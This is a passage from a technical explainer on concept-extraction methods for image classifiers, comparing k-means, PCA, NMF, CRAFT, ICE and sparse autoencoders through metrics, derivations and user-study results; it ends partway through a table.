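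Some empirical evidence also supports using the last layer. Fel, Boutin and colleagues applied k-means, PCA and NMF to the outputs of different blocks of a ResNet50, and the last block tended to score best on their measures of extraction quality.

### One problem with three sets of constraints

In the common formulation of Fel, Boutin and colleagues, which has the sparse autoencoder as a fourth case, k-means, PCA and NMF differ only in these constraints:

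| Method | Constraint on Z | Constraint on D |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | a single 1 in each row, otherwise zeros | none |
| PCA | none | perpendicular columns of length 1 (DᵀD = I) |
| NMF | no negative entries | no negative entries |

These constraints determine which method can reconstruct activations best. By a standard theorem, PCA without mean subtraction approximates A at least as closely as any other product of two matrices with k columns each. NMF solves the same problem but requires both matrices to be non-negative, so its error is at least as large. When the activations are non-negative, k-means cluster centers are too, so every k-means solution also satisfies NMF's constraints. The best NMF solution is therefore at least as accurate as the best k-means solution. Experiments are needed only to measure the size of the gaps.

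To measure the gaps, Fel, Boutin and colleagues applied the methods to the next-to-last layer of three networks. They used ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class, presumably including crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs of each class. For ResNet50 they obtained these figures:

| Measure | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
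| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Shift of the whole distribution (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from real activations (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

NMF reconstructs the activations slightly less accurately than PCA, and k-means does considerably worse, but all three errors are large. If the errors are ratios of lengths, as the term "relative ℓ₂" suggests, NMF's error of 0.57 means that it leaves about a third of the squared activations unexplained (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

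The sparsity scores are evidently the share of zeros in the code, although the paper's text defines sparsity as the share of nonzero entries. K-means uses exactly one element per image, so its score of 0.95 implies a dictionary of 20 elements. NMF's score of 0.44 means it uses about 11 of the 20 on average. PCA uses all 20, so NMF is sparser, but a person would still have to look at about 11 concepts to account for one image. NMF's codes were sparser on the other two networks, scoring 0.68 on EfficientNetV2 and 0.64 on MobileNetV2, which is about six or seven active elements per image.

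The last two rows of the table report two tests of whether rebuilt activations stay realistic. This matters because g learned to process real activations, and its output for very different ones may mean little. The first test, which Fel, Boutin and colleagues call FID, measures the Wasserstein distance between the set of original activations and the set of rebuilt ones. This is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The second test, which they call OOD for "out of distribution", measures how far each rebuilt activation lies from the nearest original ones.

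The first test measures how well a method preserves the distribution of activations, and the second measures how realistic the individual rebuilt activations are. A method that rebuilt every image as the same real activation would do well on the second test and badly on the first. K-means comes closest to this fault because it rebuilds all members of a cluster as the same center. PCA has the opposite problem because it can produce negative values, which never occur after a ReLU. As expected, PCA preserved the distribution best on ResNet50 but produced the least realistic individual activations. NMF and k-means tied on both tests there, and NMF's expected advantage appeared only on the other two networks, where it preserved the distribution better than k-means (0.38 against 0.46 on EfficientNetV2, 0.24 against 0.33 on MobileNetV2).

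PCA has another weakness that these figures do not measure. Its directions follow the differences between images, so a pattern present in every image does not contribute to them. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA may miss as a concept for a dog class because every image contains one. The requirement that directions be perpendicular is also doubtful within a single class, because its images tend to lie close together in the last layers of a network.

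Fel, Boutin and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise, partly because it is much more consistent than PCA from one data sample to the next. The best choice depends on the network and on what the user needs. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) compares the same three methods, each with 20 concepts, on a classifier that represents objects in three dimensions. Accuracy was almost identical, at 99.36% for k-means, 99.39% for PCA and 99.25% for NMF. The researchers chose k-means because it had the sparsest codes and the best faithfulness score (0.32, against 0.39 for PCA and 0.83 for NMF; lower is better).

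Later papers differ on where ICE belongs in this scheme. Fel, Boutin and colleagues list it under both PCA and NMF, while Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, list it only under PCA. Zhang and colleagues tested PCA, but they recommend the NMF version, which is also the one in their paper's title.

NMF also requires non-negative activations, which k-means and PCA do not. Many newer vision models have layers with negative activations. Fel, Lubana and colleagues therefore replaced NMF with two variants in their comparison on four large vision models. Semi-NMF keeps the codes non-negative but allows negative entries in the dictionary, and Convex-NMF builds each dictionary element as a weighted average of actual activations.

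### How well the concepts preserve predictions

A small reconstruction error is useful only if it leaves the network's predictions largely unchanged. Zhang and colleagues measured this fidelity in two ways. The first is the share of images that keep the same predicted label when g receives the rebuilt activations. The second is the sum over all images of the absolute change in the correct class's score, divided by the sum of the absolute original scores. The second measure also captures changes too small to alter the label.

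Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate dictionary to each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet and the 200 in CUB, a bird photo dataset, and varied the number of concepts from 5 to 50. Fidelity rose with the number of concepts for all three methods. PCA had the highest fidelity on both measures, followed closely by NMF, and k-means had the lowest. The gap between PCA and NMF widened as the number of concepts grew. They point out that PCA keeps its existing directions when it adds the next best one, while NMF has to readjust all its elements each time. NMF also lacks the constant offset that PCA gains by subtracting the average.

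No setting reached perfect fidelity, so some explanations will be wrong. Where this is unacceptable, Zhang and colleagues suggest discarding the end of the original network and making predictions with the approximate model. With 30 or more concepts from NMF or PCA, this lowers accuracy by 2–5%, but the explanation then exactly describes the model in use.

More recent tests differ on how well ICE preserves a network's predictions. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, ran it with 25 concepts per class on 500 ImageNet classes and found that 99.7% of a ResNet34's predictions stayed the same, as did 99.5% for a ResNet50 trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. *FACE* reports notable losses of accuracy in some classes with both ICE and CRAFT, even though it started from images that the network had classified correctly. It used only ten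 ImageNet classes and five from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The results may both be right, because an average over 500 classes can hide poor results in a few of them.

The predicted label can also stay the same when the probabilities behind it change a lot. *FACE* measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. On ImageNet with a ResNet34, ICE reconstructed the activations more accurately than CRAFT (mean squared error of 0.296 against 0.451) but preserved the predictions less well (KL divergence of 0.359 against 0.240).

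NMF weights errors in all neurons equally, but the class scores depend more on some neurons than on others. Suppose a class score is ten times the activation of neuron 1 and ignores neuron 2. An error of 0.1 in neuron 1 changes the score by 1, and the same error in neuron 2 doesn't change it, but both add the same amount to NMF's objective. A sufficiently small reconstruction error guarantees a small change in the scores, as Akash and colleagues note, but how small it must be depends on the classifier's weights.

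The method introduced in *FACE* adds the missing term to the objective:

½‖A − ZDᵀ‖²_F + λ · KL(g(A) ‖ g(ZDᵀ))

The KL term compares the class probabilities before and after reconstruction, and λ sets its weight. On ImageNet, adding this term reduced the divergence to 0.220 for the ResNet34, only slightly below CRAFT's, and to 0.221 for a MobileNetV2, compared with 0.469 for ICE and 0.400 for CRAFT. The reconstruction error for the ResNet34 rose to 0.497. The concepts also did better when the researchers removed them or added them back one at a time, which is more informative because a method that minimizes the divergence directly ought to score well on it. Values of λ above about 1,000 made the results worse on ImageNet and COCO. The researchers did not ask people whether the new concepts were still understandable.

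ICE has high label agreement but performs poorly when its concepts are removed. Akash and colleagues deleted each method's concepts in order of importance and scored how quickly accuracy fell, with 1 as the fastest possible fall. On ImageNet, ICE scored 0.545, CRAFT 0.808 and the method from *FACE* 0.939. The order of deletion affects these scores, so the dictionary may not be the only cause of the differences. ICE may score low because it spreads the evidence for a class over many overlapping concepts, so that deleting the first few leaves enough to recognize the class.

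Akash and colleagues' own method, LAD, chooses the codes before learning the dictionary, whereas NMF learns both together. A language model proposes 25 phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, then rates every phrase at every grid position. These ratings become Z, and with Z fixed, learning D is a convex problem. Fitting a class takes 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT, but LAD also needs about 15 seconds once per class to generate the phrases. LAD's deletion score on ImageNet was 0.902, and it fell to 0.507 when NMF learned the codes from the same activations. Label agreement was 100% in both cases, so dictionaries can preserve the labels equally well and still divide up the evidence very differently.

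### What people could recognize

PCA has higher fidelity, but people also need to understand its directions. To test how well people understood the concepts, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 157 participants to nine groups, one for each combination of three factorizations and three settings. Participants saw an image with one highlighted concept and five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. They picked the candidate that matched the highlighted region, then described each candidate in one or two words. After five practice images, each participant answered for 15 test images.

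Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The groups' average accuracies were as follows, with the p-value for the difference between NMF and k-means in the last column:

| Network and dataset | NMF | k-means | PCA | p, NMF against k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | 0.019 |
| ResNet50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 1.00 |

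NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001). Its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The other two results do not show that the methods are equally good, because a study with about 17 people per group could easily miss a moderate difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude only that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those from clustering. They also state that clustering beats PCA, but their p-values support this only for the two ResNet50 settings, not for Inception-V3 (p = 0.754).

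The design favors clear examples because each image came from the 10% of test images that activated the concept most strongly, and the candidates were the five concepts with the highest weights out of ten. The scores are therefore limited evidence about weak or unimportant concepts. The researchers also excluded participants who scored below 20%, which may have raised the averages of the weaker methods most. The k-means groups saw clusters of grid positions rather than image segments. Zhang and colleagues assumed the two would be similar but did not compare ICE with ACE itself.

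The methods differed less clearly on the one- or two-word descriptions. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the participants' descriptions were by converting the words into vectors, with related words close together. NMF had the highest average similarity in both ImageNet settings, but the differences were not significant. For the bird photographs, NMF and k-means tied at 0.70, and both scored significantly higher than PCA, at 0.59. People evidently match a concept to its examples more reliably than they agree on a name for it.

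Participants' ratings and confidence poorly reflected their accuracy. They rated the explanations about equally understandable, satisfying, sufficient and complete across methods. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts chose the right concept only half as often as those who saw NMF's, but reported about the same average confidence (78.3% versus 77.7%).

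## How CRAFT finds, splits and locates concepts

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) uses NMF, as ICE does, but applies it to random crops of images instead of single grid positions. It can also split concepts that are hard to interpret and draw a separate heatmap for each concept. It ranks concepts by their Sobol indices, which measure how much the model's output varies with a concept's coefficient.

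### From a predicted class to a dictionary

Fel, Picard and colleagues extract the concepts of a class as follows.

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, whether rightly or wrongly.
2. Cut random crops from them and resize each crop to the network's input size.
3. Pass the crops through h, the part of the network before the chosen layer, and average each channel over the grid. Every crop becomes a row of A with p numbers.
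4. Factor A into ZDᵀ with NMF.
5. Display each concept by the crops with the highest entries in its column of Z.
6. For a new image, keep D fixed and find the code by non-negative least squares.

Step 1 selects images by the network's predictions rather than by their labels, because the aim is to understand the network. A sample of only correctly classified images could also hide a bias. CRAFT therefore includes images that the network misclassifies as shovels when it extracts the concepts for "shovel".

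CRAFT uses crops instead of ACE's superpixels to avoid gray padding. Modern networks are routinely trained on cropped and resized images, so an enlarged crop resembles their training data. A crop also includes whatever surrounds a pattern, so many crops show several things at once, and NMF can represent such mixtures. Enlarging the crops still removes information about size, one of the objections to ACE in industrial inspection.

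For the class "chain saw", the concepts CRAFT found in a ResNet50 appeared to be the saw's engine, its blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. When Fel, Picard and colleagues repeated the extraction on a ResNet50 with random weights, the three most important concepts grouped crops mainly by color. The original concepts therefore depended on what the network had learned, not only on the photographs or NMF. This check covered only one class.

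### Why a pattern's position drops out

Averaging in step 3 makes the result independent of where a pattern lies in the grid. Suppose a grid has four positions and grass produces the activations (0, 1, 2) at one of them, with zeros elsewhere. The average is (0, 0.25, 0.5) whichever position contains the grass. A crop full of grass averages to (0, 1, 2), which points in the same direction, so NMF can represent both crops with the element (0, 1, 2), with coefficients of 0.25 and 1.

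ICE skips the averaging and gives every grid position its own row. According to Fel, Picard and colleagues, ICE may therefore find one concept for grass at the top of an image and another for grass at the bottom. They offer this as an example, not a measured result. ICE doesn't record positions, and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so grass at the top and bottom would become separate concepts only if its activations differed between the two places. This can happen because each activation also depends on the surrounding pixels, which might be sky in one place and a dog's paws in the other. Activations near the border can also differ because the network pads the image there.

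Averaging over positions weakens small patterns. A pattern that occupies one of 49 positions adds only 1/49 of its activation to the average, so CRAFT depends on some of the crops enlarging it. At the last convolutional block of a ResNet50, averaging loses nothing the classifier uses, because the network itself averages each channel over positions there. At earlier layers, the rest of the network needs a full grid as input, so CRAFT can't directly turn a rebuilt average into a prediction. Averaging also discards the concept's location in the image, which CRAFT has to recover separately.

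### Splitting an unclear concept

The last layers can be a poor place to look for concepts, even though they are close to the network's answer. To separate classes with flat boundaries, a classifier brings the activations of each class together, partly blending the patterns that make up the class. Researchers call the end point of this process neural collapse. Fel, Picard and colleagues suggest that neural collapse explains why some concepts look like an indecipherable mixture of image crops. The patterns may still be separate at an earlier layer.

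Suppose concept j is unclear. CRAFT takes the crops with the highest coefficients for it,

{xᵢ : Zᵢⱼ > λⱼ},

where λⱼ is the 90th percentile of column j of Z, so that 10% of the crops remain. It computes the activations of these crops at an earlier layer and factors them with NMF again. The new dictionary elements are sub-concepts of concept j, and the user can split them again in the same way.

In the paper's example, CRAFT first finds concepts C₁, C₂ and so on for the whole ImageNet class "parachute". It then takes the crops that contain the most of C₂ and divides them into three sub-concepts one layer earlier. ACE and ICE can be seen as doing one step of this recursion, since they start with images that the output layer groups into one class and decompose them at an earlier layer.

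The sub-concepts do not add up to their parent concept, because they are directions in the activation space of a different layer, usually with a different number of neurons. Only the shared crops connect them to the parent. Unless the user cuts new crops, an initial 1,000 leaves 100 for the first split and 10 for a further split of a sub-concept. The user also still has to decide which concepts are unclear and which earlier layer to try, although Fel, Picard and colleagues present recursion as a remedy for having to choose a layer in advance.

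The CRAFT paper tested whether splitting concepts helps. Its participants were 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 with no such expertise. In each round, they saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that came from a different concept. Everyone completed 15 rounds with concepts and 15 with sub-concepts. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Participants | Concepts | Sub-concepts | p-value |
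|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 0.18 |
| Lay people | 61.1% | 67.0% | 0.043 |

Both groups did far better than chance, so the original concepts were already fairly coherent. The improvement from splitting is modest. It is not statistically significant for the experts, and for lay people it is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level and would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing two groups. These scores cannot be compared with those from ACE's odd-one-out study, which used different images and a different task design.

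In a second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group of crops it fitted better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76.1% of the time and lay people 75.0% (p < 0.001 for both). This preference is unsurprising, since a narrower group of similar crops will usually look like a better fit. The studies didn't include a comparison in which the same crops were split at the original layer, so the results don't show whether moving to an earlier layer made the groups more coherent.

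### Differentiating through the factorization

ICE shows where a concept lies by displaying its code at each grid position. CRAFT's code describes the whole image, so Fel, Picard and colleagues instead ask which pixels would change a given coefficient. Many heatmap methods answer this question for a class score by using its derivative with respect to the pixels. Applying them to a concept requires the derivative of its coefficient, which the chain rule divides into two parts:

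∂z/∂x = (∂z/∂a)(∂a/∂x)

Here x is the image, a is its vector of averaged activations and z is its code. Standard software computes ∂a/∂x by backpropagation, which works backward through the network's layers. The difficulty is ∂z/∂a, because no single formula gives z. It is the solution of a minimization problem:

minimize ½‖a − zDᵀ‖² subject to z ≥ 0

One tempting shortcut is the pseudo-inverse, a matrix that gives the least-squares solution of a = zDᵀ directly. Its derivative is easy to compute, but it ignores the condition z ≥ 0 and can therefore return negative coefficients. In the earlier example with fur = (2, 1, 0) and grass = (0, 1, 2), ordinary least squares gave the activations (4, 1, 0) a negative grass coefficient, while non-negative least squares set it to zero. The derivatives differ as well:

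| Derivative of the coefficient | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur, pseudo-inverse | 0.42 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Fur, non-negative code | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Grass, pseudo-inverse | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Grass, non-negative code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the pseudo-inverse, a heatmap for grass could highlight pixels even though grass has a coefficient of zero. The correct derivative is zero, because a small change in the activations leaves that coefficient at zero.

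CRAFT obtains the correct derivatives from the conditions that any solution must satisfy, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Let μ be the derivative of the error with respect to z. The conditions are

μ = (zDᵀ − a)D, z ≥ 0, μ ≥ 0, z ∘ μ = 0.

The last condition means that, for every concept, at least one of zⱼ and μⱼ is zero. If a concept is present, the error must be flat in its coefficient, because otherwise a small change in the coefficient would reduce the error. If a concept is absent, the error may rise as its coefficient increases from zero. In the example, z = (1.8, 0) and μ = (0, 0.8), so adding grass would make the reconstruction worse.

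The two equations among these conditions can be written together as F(z, μ, a) = 0. When the activations change slightly, z and μ must change in a way that keeps F at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this requirement into a formula for the derivative:

∂(z, μ)/∂a = −(∂F/∂(z, μ))⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

This avoids differentiating through every iteration of the NMF solver. For a fixed dictionary with linearly independent elements, absent concepts have a derivative of zero, and the others have the derivative of ordinary least squares using only the concepts that are present. The formula fails where a concept is just about to appear, with both zⱼ and μⱼ equal to zero, because the derivative jumps there.

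Fel, Picard and colleagues state the formula for the full NMF problem, in which D can also vary. A widely used NMF program does not return μ, so they wrote a solver that does. Their solver starts from that program's solution, which speeds up convergence. It solves a linear system step by step instead of computing the corresponding inverse matrix, which would require too much computation.

With the derivative, any gradient-based heatmap method can use a concept's coefficient in place of a class score. Fel, Picard and colleagues call the resulting heatmaps concept attribution maps. Methods that cover or alter parts of the image do not need the derivative, because they only recompute the code for each altered image.

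The maps have the same limits as the heatmap method used to make them. For "chain saw", the researchers used Grad-CAM, which weights each channel's activation map by its gradient, adds the maps and keeps the positive values. At the last block of a ResNet50, this produces a 7 × 7 map, as coarse as those from ICE. Computing gradients for individual pixels gives finer maps, but these gradients are often noisy.

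A newer method, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), locates concepts without differentiating through NMF. It reduces each concept vector to one weight per channel and uses these weights to add up the activation maps. Its concepts come from phrases that a language model proposes and a segmentation network finds in the images. In a user study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right one of five candidates 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD. The study did not include CRAFT, so it does not show whether ConEx or CRAFT locates concepts better.

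The maps and crops together can expose a shortcut. In his thesis, Fel applied CRAFT to a ResNet50 that classifies French railway signals. For red and orange signals, the most important concepts lay on the light itself. For white signals, the most important concept was a distortion along the borders of the images. Heatmaps had already made him suspicious of this class, and CRAFT helped him identify the problem more specifically. Less important concepts also contributed to the scores of several other signals. Fel proposes that heatmaps may hide such "support concepts" by drawing attention to the strongest regions, but leaves this to future work.

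### Learning to predict the model

Recognizing a concept is easier than using it to anticipate what a network will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a benchmark for the harder task and tested six heatmap methods with 1,150 online participants. Each participant studied five images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without explanations. They did this three times. Other participants saw the same kind of training images and predictions with no explanations. The score, called utility, is

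utility = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations,

averaged over the three tests. A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. Since participants predict the model's answer and not the correct one, a persuasive explanation that misrepresents the model should lower the score. Removing the explanations during the tests also prevents people from reading the answer off them.

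The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf.** The researchers trained a network on biased photographs, so that it relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. In half of the images shown, its answer was wrong.
- **Leaves.** A network distinguishes two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes. Participants have to find out which details matter, such as the veins or the leaf's edge.
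- **Kit fox or red fox.** A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet often confuses these two species. Half of its answers in the study were wrong, so recognizing the species was no help in predicting them.

Fel, Picard and colleagues used the same benchmark to test ACE and CRAFT, including a version of CRAFT that showed the crops without the concept attribution maps.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
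|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Map unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

(Saliency uses the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.)

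On huskies and wolves, CRAFT raised average accuracy from about 62% to 94%. The highest possible utility was 1.62, so CRAFT's score of 1.53 left little room for improvement. The rule was also easy to state once someone had noticed it, and a concept whose crops all show snow almost reveals it. The crops alone scored well above ACE, and the maps added another 0.15.

The evidence from leaves is weaker. Average accuracy was 86% with CRAFT, 85% with saliency maps and 75% without explanations. With roughly 30 people per group, a difference of about one percentage point is too small to show that concepts work better than heatmaps on this task. CRAFT's lead over ACE was larger, with scores of 1.15 and 1.05 respectively.

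Fel, Picard and colleagues also took the baseline and heatmap scores from the earlier study and recruited new participants only for ACE and CRAFT, so any difference between the two groups of participants would affect these comparisons. Such a difference is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 30 percentage points on huskies and wolves, but it could easily explain small differences on leaves.

### Why the foxes remained unpredictable

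On foxes, people who saw CRAFT's explanations predicted the model's output correctly 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. People who saw no explanations were correct 60% of the time, and no method improved on that. The explanations may have distracted people or suggested false rules, but the CRAFT group had only 22 participants, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Colin and colleagues had already looked for reasons why heatmaps failed here. They measured how well the heatmaps reflected what the model used by deleting the highlighted pixels and recording how far the class score fell, but the results did not explain the failure. Neither did the heatmaps' visual complexity, which they estimated from how well the images compressed. The similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions fitted better. Across the tasks, heatmaps were less useful when these regions looked alike,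 and those for the two fox species looked very similar.

Colin and colleagues concluded that heatmaps leave out information people need in such cases. A heatmap can highlight a fox's ears without showing whether the network responds to their length, shape or color. CRAFT was meant to supply that information, but it did not help with the foxes either. Either its concepts did not supply it, or the task was difficult for another reason.

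Both are plausible. Crops may show ears clearly and still leave people unsure which property of the ears matters. CRAFT also fits a separate dictionary to each class, while the choice between two fox species depends on the difference between their scores. If both species have a concept that looks like "ears", a person has to judge which network response is stronger, and the crops barely help with that. Recursion might separate finer details, but the benchmark did not test this. The model's mistakes may also follow no simple rule that people could learn from 15 examples, in which case even an accurate explanation would fail.

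The failure may not be specific to CRAFT. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, later ran a version of the benchmark with 465 participants and replaced the leaves with otters and beavers. Their method links the features behind a prediction to image regions by blurring a region and checking whether the feature switches off. It scored higher than ACE and CRAFT on all three tasks, but its utility on foxes was only 0.98.

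The foxes in this version were much easier to predict. People without explanations were right 84–89% of the time, compared with 59–62% in the original study, so explanations could improve their accuracy only a little. ACE's score on huskies and wolves also changed, from 1.15 to 1.01. Utility evidently depends on the images and participants as well as the explanation method, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

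## Overcomplete dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

ACE, ICE and CRAFT learn a separate dictionary for each class, so the classes cannot be compared directly. A single dictionary for all classes would allow this comparison. If the superposition hypothesis is right, that dictionary would have to be overcomplete to cover everything the network can detect.

### Why a perfect reconstruction proves little

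An undercomplete dictionary has to compress the activations, so its reconstruction error indicates how well its elements fit the data. This stops being true once NMF has at least as many elements as neurons. If k = p and the activations are non-negative, one can set D to the identity matrix I and Z to A:

ZDᵀ = AI = A

Both matrices are non-negative and the error is zero, but the dictionary contains only the original neurons, including the polysemantic ones. With k > p, the extra elements can be anything, as long as their coefficients are zero. No dictionary can have a lower error, so the NMF objective does not favor concepts such as wheels and fur over neurons.

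Many other solutions are equally exact. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three elements: the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the diagonal, (1, 1). The activations (1, 1) equal the diagonal element, the sum of the two axis elements, or half the diagonal element plus half of each axis element. Because all of these give the same reconstruction, the choice between them has to be based on sparsity.

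The diagonal code has one nonzero entry and the axis code has two, so the diagonal code is sparser. The number of nonzero entries changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimize by gradient descent, so many methods instead use the L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The elements then need a fixed length, because otherwise doubling an element and halving its coefficient would lower the norm without changing the reconstruction. With length 1, the diagonal element is (0.71, 0.71), and (1, 1) requires a coefficient of 1.41, so the L1 norm is 1.41, compared with 1 + 1 = 2 for the axis code.

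The two criteria can disagree. The activations (3, 1) need two elements whether one uses both axes or the diagonal and the first axis, but the L1 norm is 4 for the first code and 3.41 for the second.

The sparsest code can also be the wrong one. Suppose the first axis stands for "dog" and the second for whatever distinguishes poodles from other dogs. A poodle then has activations (1, 1), and the better description uses both axes because a poodle is also a dog. Sparsity instead favors a single "poodle" element and leaves "dog" at zero, a problem researchers call feature absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* with 20 synthetic features, some of which were special cases of others. In a standard sparse autoencoder, the elements for the general features stayed at zero whenever a more specific one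 was active.

### From sparse coding to 10,000 ImageNet concepts

Sparse coding began in neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary for small patches of natural photographs and required the codes to be sparse. The learned elements resembled short edges at various positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. A 1997 paper extended the method to overcomplete dictionaries. Concept extraction applies the same idea to a network's activations instead of pixels.

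Researchers also applied sparse coding to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which participants had to find the word that did not belong in a group. Participants succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from the original vectors and 71% of the time when they came from sparse codes.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, built an overcomplete dictionary for images with NMF. They passed the 1.2 million ImageNet training images through a ResNet50 and treated each of the 49 grid positions in its last layer as a separate sample, which gave about 58 million samples with 2,048 channels each. They fitted the dictionary to all of these samples with k = 10,000 concepts, or 10 for each of the 1,000 classes. They computed codes for new images by non-negative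 least squares, as CRAFT does.

This dictionary gives every image a joint code over all 10,000 concepts, unlike a collection of class dictionaries. The network's predictions from the reconstructed activations matched its original predictions more than 99% of the time. This is weak evidence for the concepts, since a dictionary of the 2,048 neurons would score 100%. The objective has no sparsity term, although non-negativity tends to produce some zeros. The starting point and stopping rule may determine which of many nearly exact dictionaries the solver returns.

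The resulting concepts nevertheless look meaningful. Fel, Béthune and colleagues grouped them into 150 clusters and examined 30, ordering them by how early in the network a linear model could decode them. Grass, sky, watermarks and blurred backgrounds came early. Parts of people came in the middle, although ImageNet has no class for humans. Ears, whiskers and insect legs appeared only near the end. Grouping single neurons might reveal some of the same patterns, so these examples do not show that the overcomplete dictionary was necessary.

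### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes sparsity an explicit goal and replaces the solver with a small network. For one row of activations a, it computes

z = σ((a − c)W + b)

â = zDᵀ + c

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset c, multiplies by a p × k weight matrix W, adds a second offset b, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the dictionary. Training adjusts W, D, b and c by gradient descent to minimize

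‖a − â‖² + λR(z) + αL

where R penalizes codes that are not sparse enough, and the optional term L discourages dead elements, which are almost never active.

A single layer may seem too simple to replace an NMF solver, but it corresponds to the solver's first step. With D fixed, start at z = 0 and take one gradient step of size η toward a lower error, then replace negative values with zero. The result is

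z = max(0, ηaD)

which is an encoder with W = ηD, no offsets and a ReLU. A solver repeats such steps until the code settles. The SAE takes only one, with weights it has learned for the purpose. This makes it fast, and because gradient descent works on small batches, the full matrices A and Z never have to be in memory together.

The main types of SAE differ in how they enforce sparsity. The original type uses a ReLU for σ and the L1 norm for R. TopK keeps the s largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each element, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

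In the two-neuron example, if the three dictionary elements have length 1, W = D and there are no offsets, the activations (1, 1) produce the values 1, 1 and 1.41 before σ is applied.

| Rule | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 1, 1.41) | (2, 2) |
| ReLU with b = −1 | (0, 0, 0.41) | (0.29, 0.29) |
| TopK with s = 1 | (0, 0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 1.2 | (0, 0, 1.41) | (1, 1) |

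A plain ReLU uses the same value to decide whether a concept is active and to set its coefficient. A negative offset that removes unwanted concepts therefore also weakens the right one. Training could compensate by increasing the weights, but the L1 penalty pushes the coefficients back down. If a concept's ideal coefficient is z₀, minimizing (z₀ − z)² + λz gives z = z₀ − λ/2. Every active coefficient is then too small by λ/2, and concepts with z₀ below λ/2 are set to zero. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes this shrinkage as the main drawback of L1.

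TopK avoids shrinkage but allows the same number of elements for an empty sky as for a crowded street. A variant called BatchTopK limits the total number across a batch of inputs, so complex inputs can use more. JumpReLU also lets the number vary, but it is difficult to train because a small change in a threshold usually leaves the code unchanged and otherwise makes it jump. Gradient descent therefore needs a smoothed approximation.

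### Negative activations and the DINOv2 comparison

Plain NMF does not work for most layers of vision transformers, which do not end in a ReLU and can have negative activations. In semi-NMF, the first of the two variants mentioned earlier, a concept can lower the activation of some neurons, but its own coefficient is still zero or positive. Convex NMF adds a constraint on the dictionary:

Dᵀ = VA, where V ≥ 0 and each row of V sums to 1

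This keeps the elements close to the data, but averages of real activations can be poor building blocks if the extreme activations are missing.

Semi-NMF has its own trivial solution, with a dictionary made of the p neuron axes and one more element that is −1 at every neuron. For a row whose lowest activation is −t, the extra element gets a coefficient of t, and each axis gets its neuron's activation plus t. These coefficients are all non-negative and reconstruct the row exactly, so an overcomplete semi-NMF needs a sparsity constraint as much as plain NMF does.

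Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared these methods on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. Each dictionary had 2,000 elements for 768 neurons, and 90% of the entries in the code were zero, so about 200 elements were active for each image patch.

| Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| SAE with JumpReLU | 89.9% |
| SAE with TopK | 89.5% |
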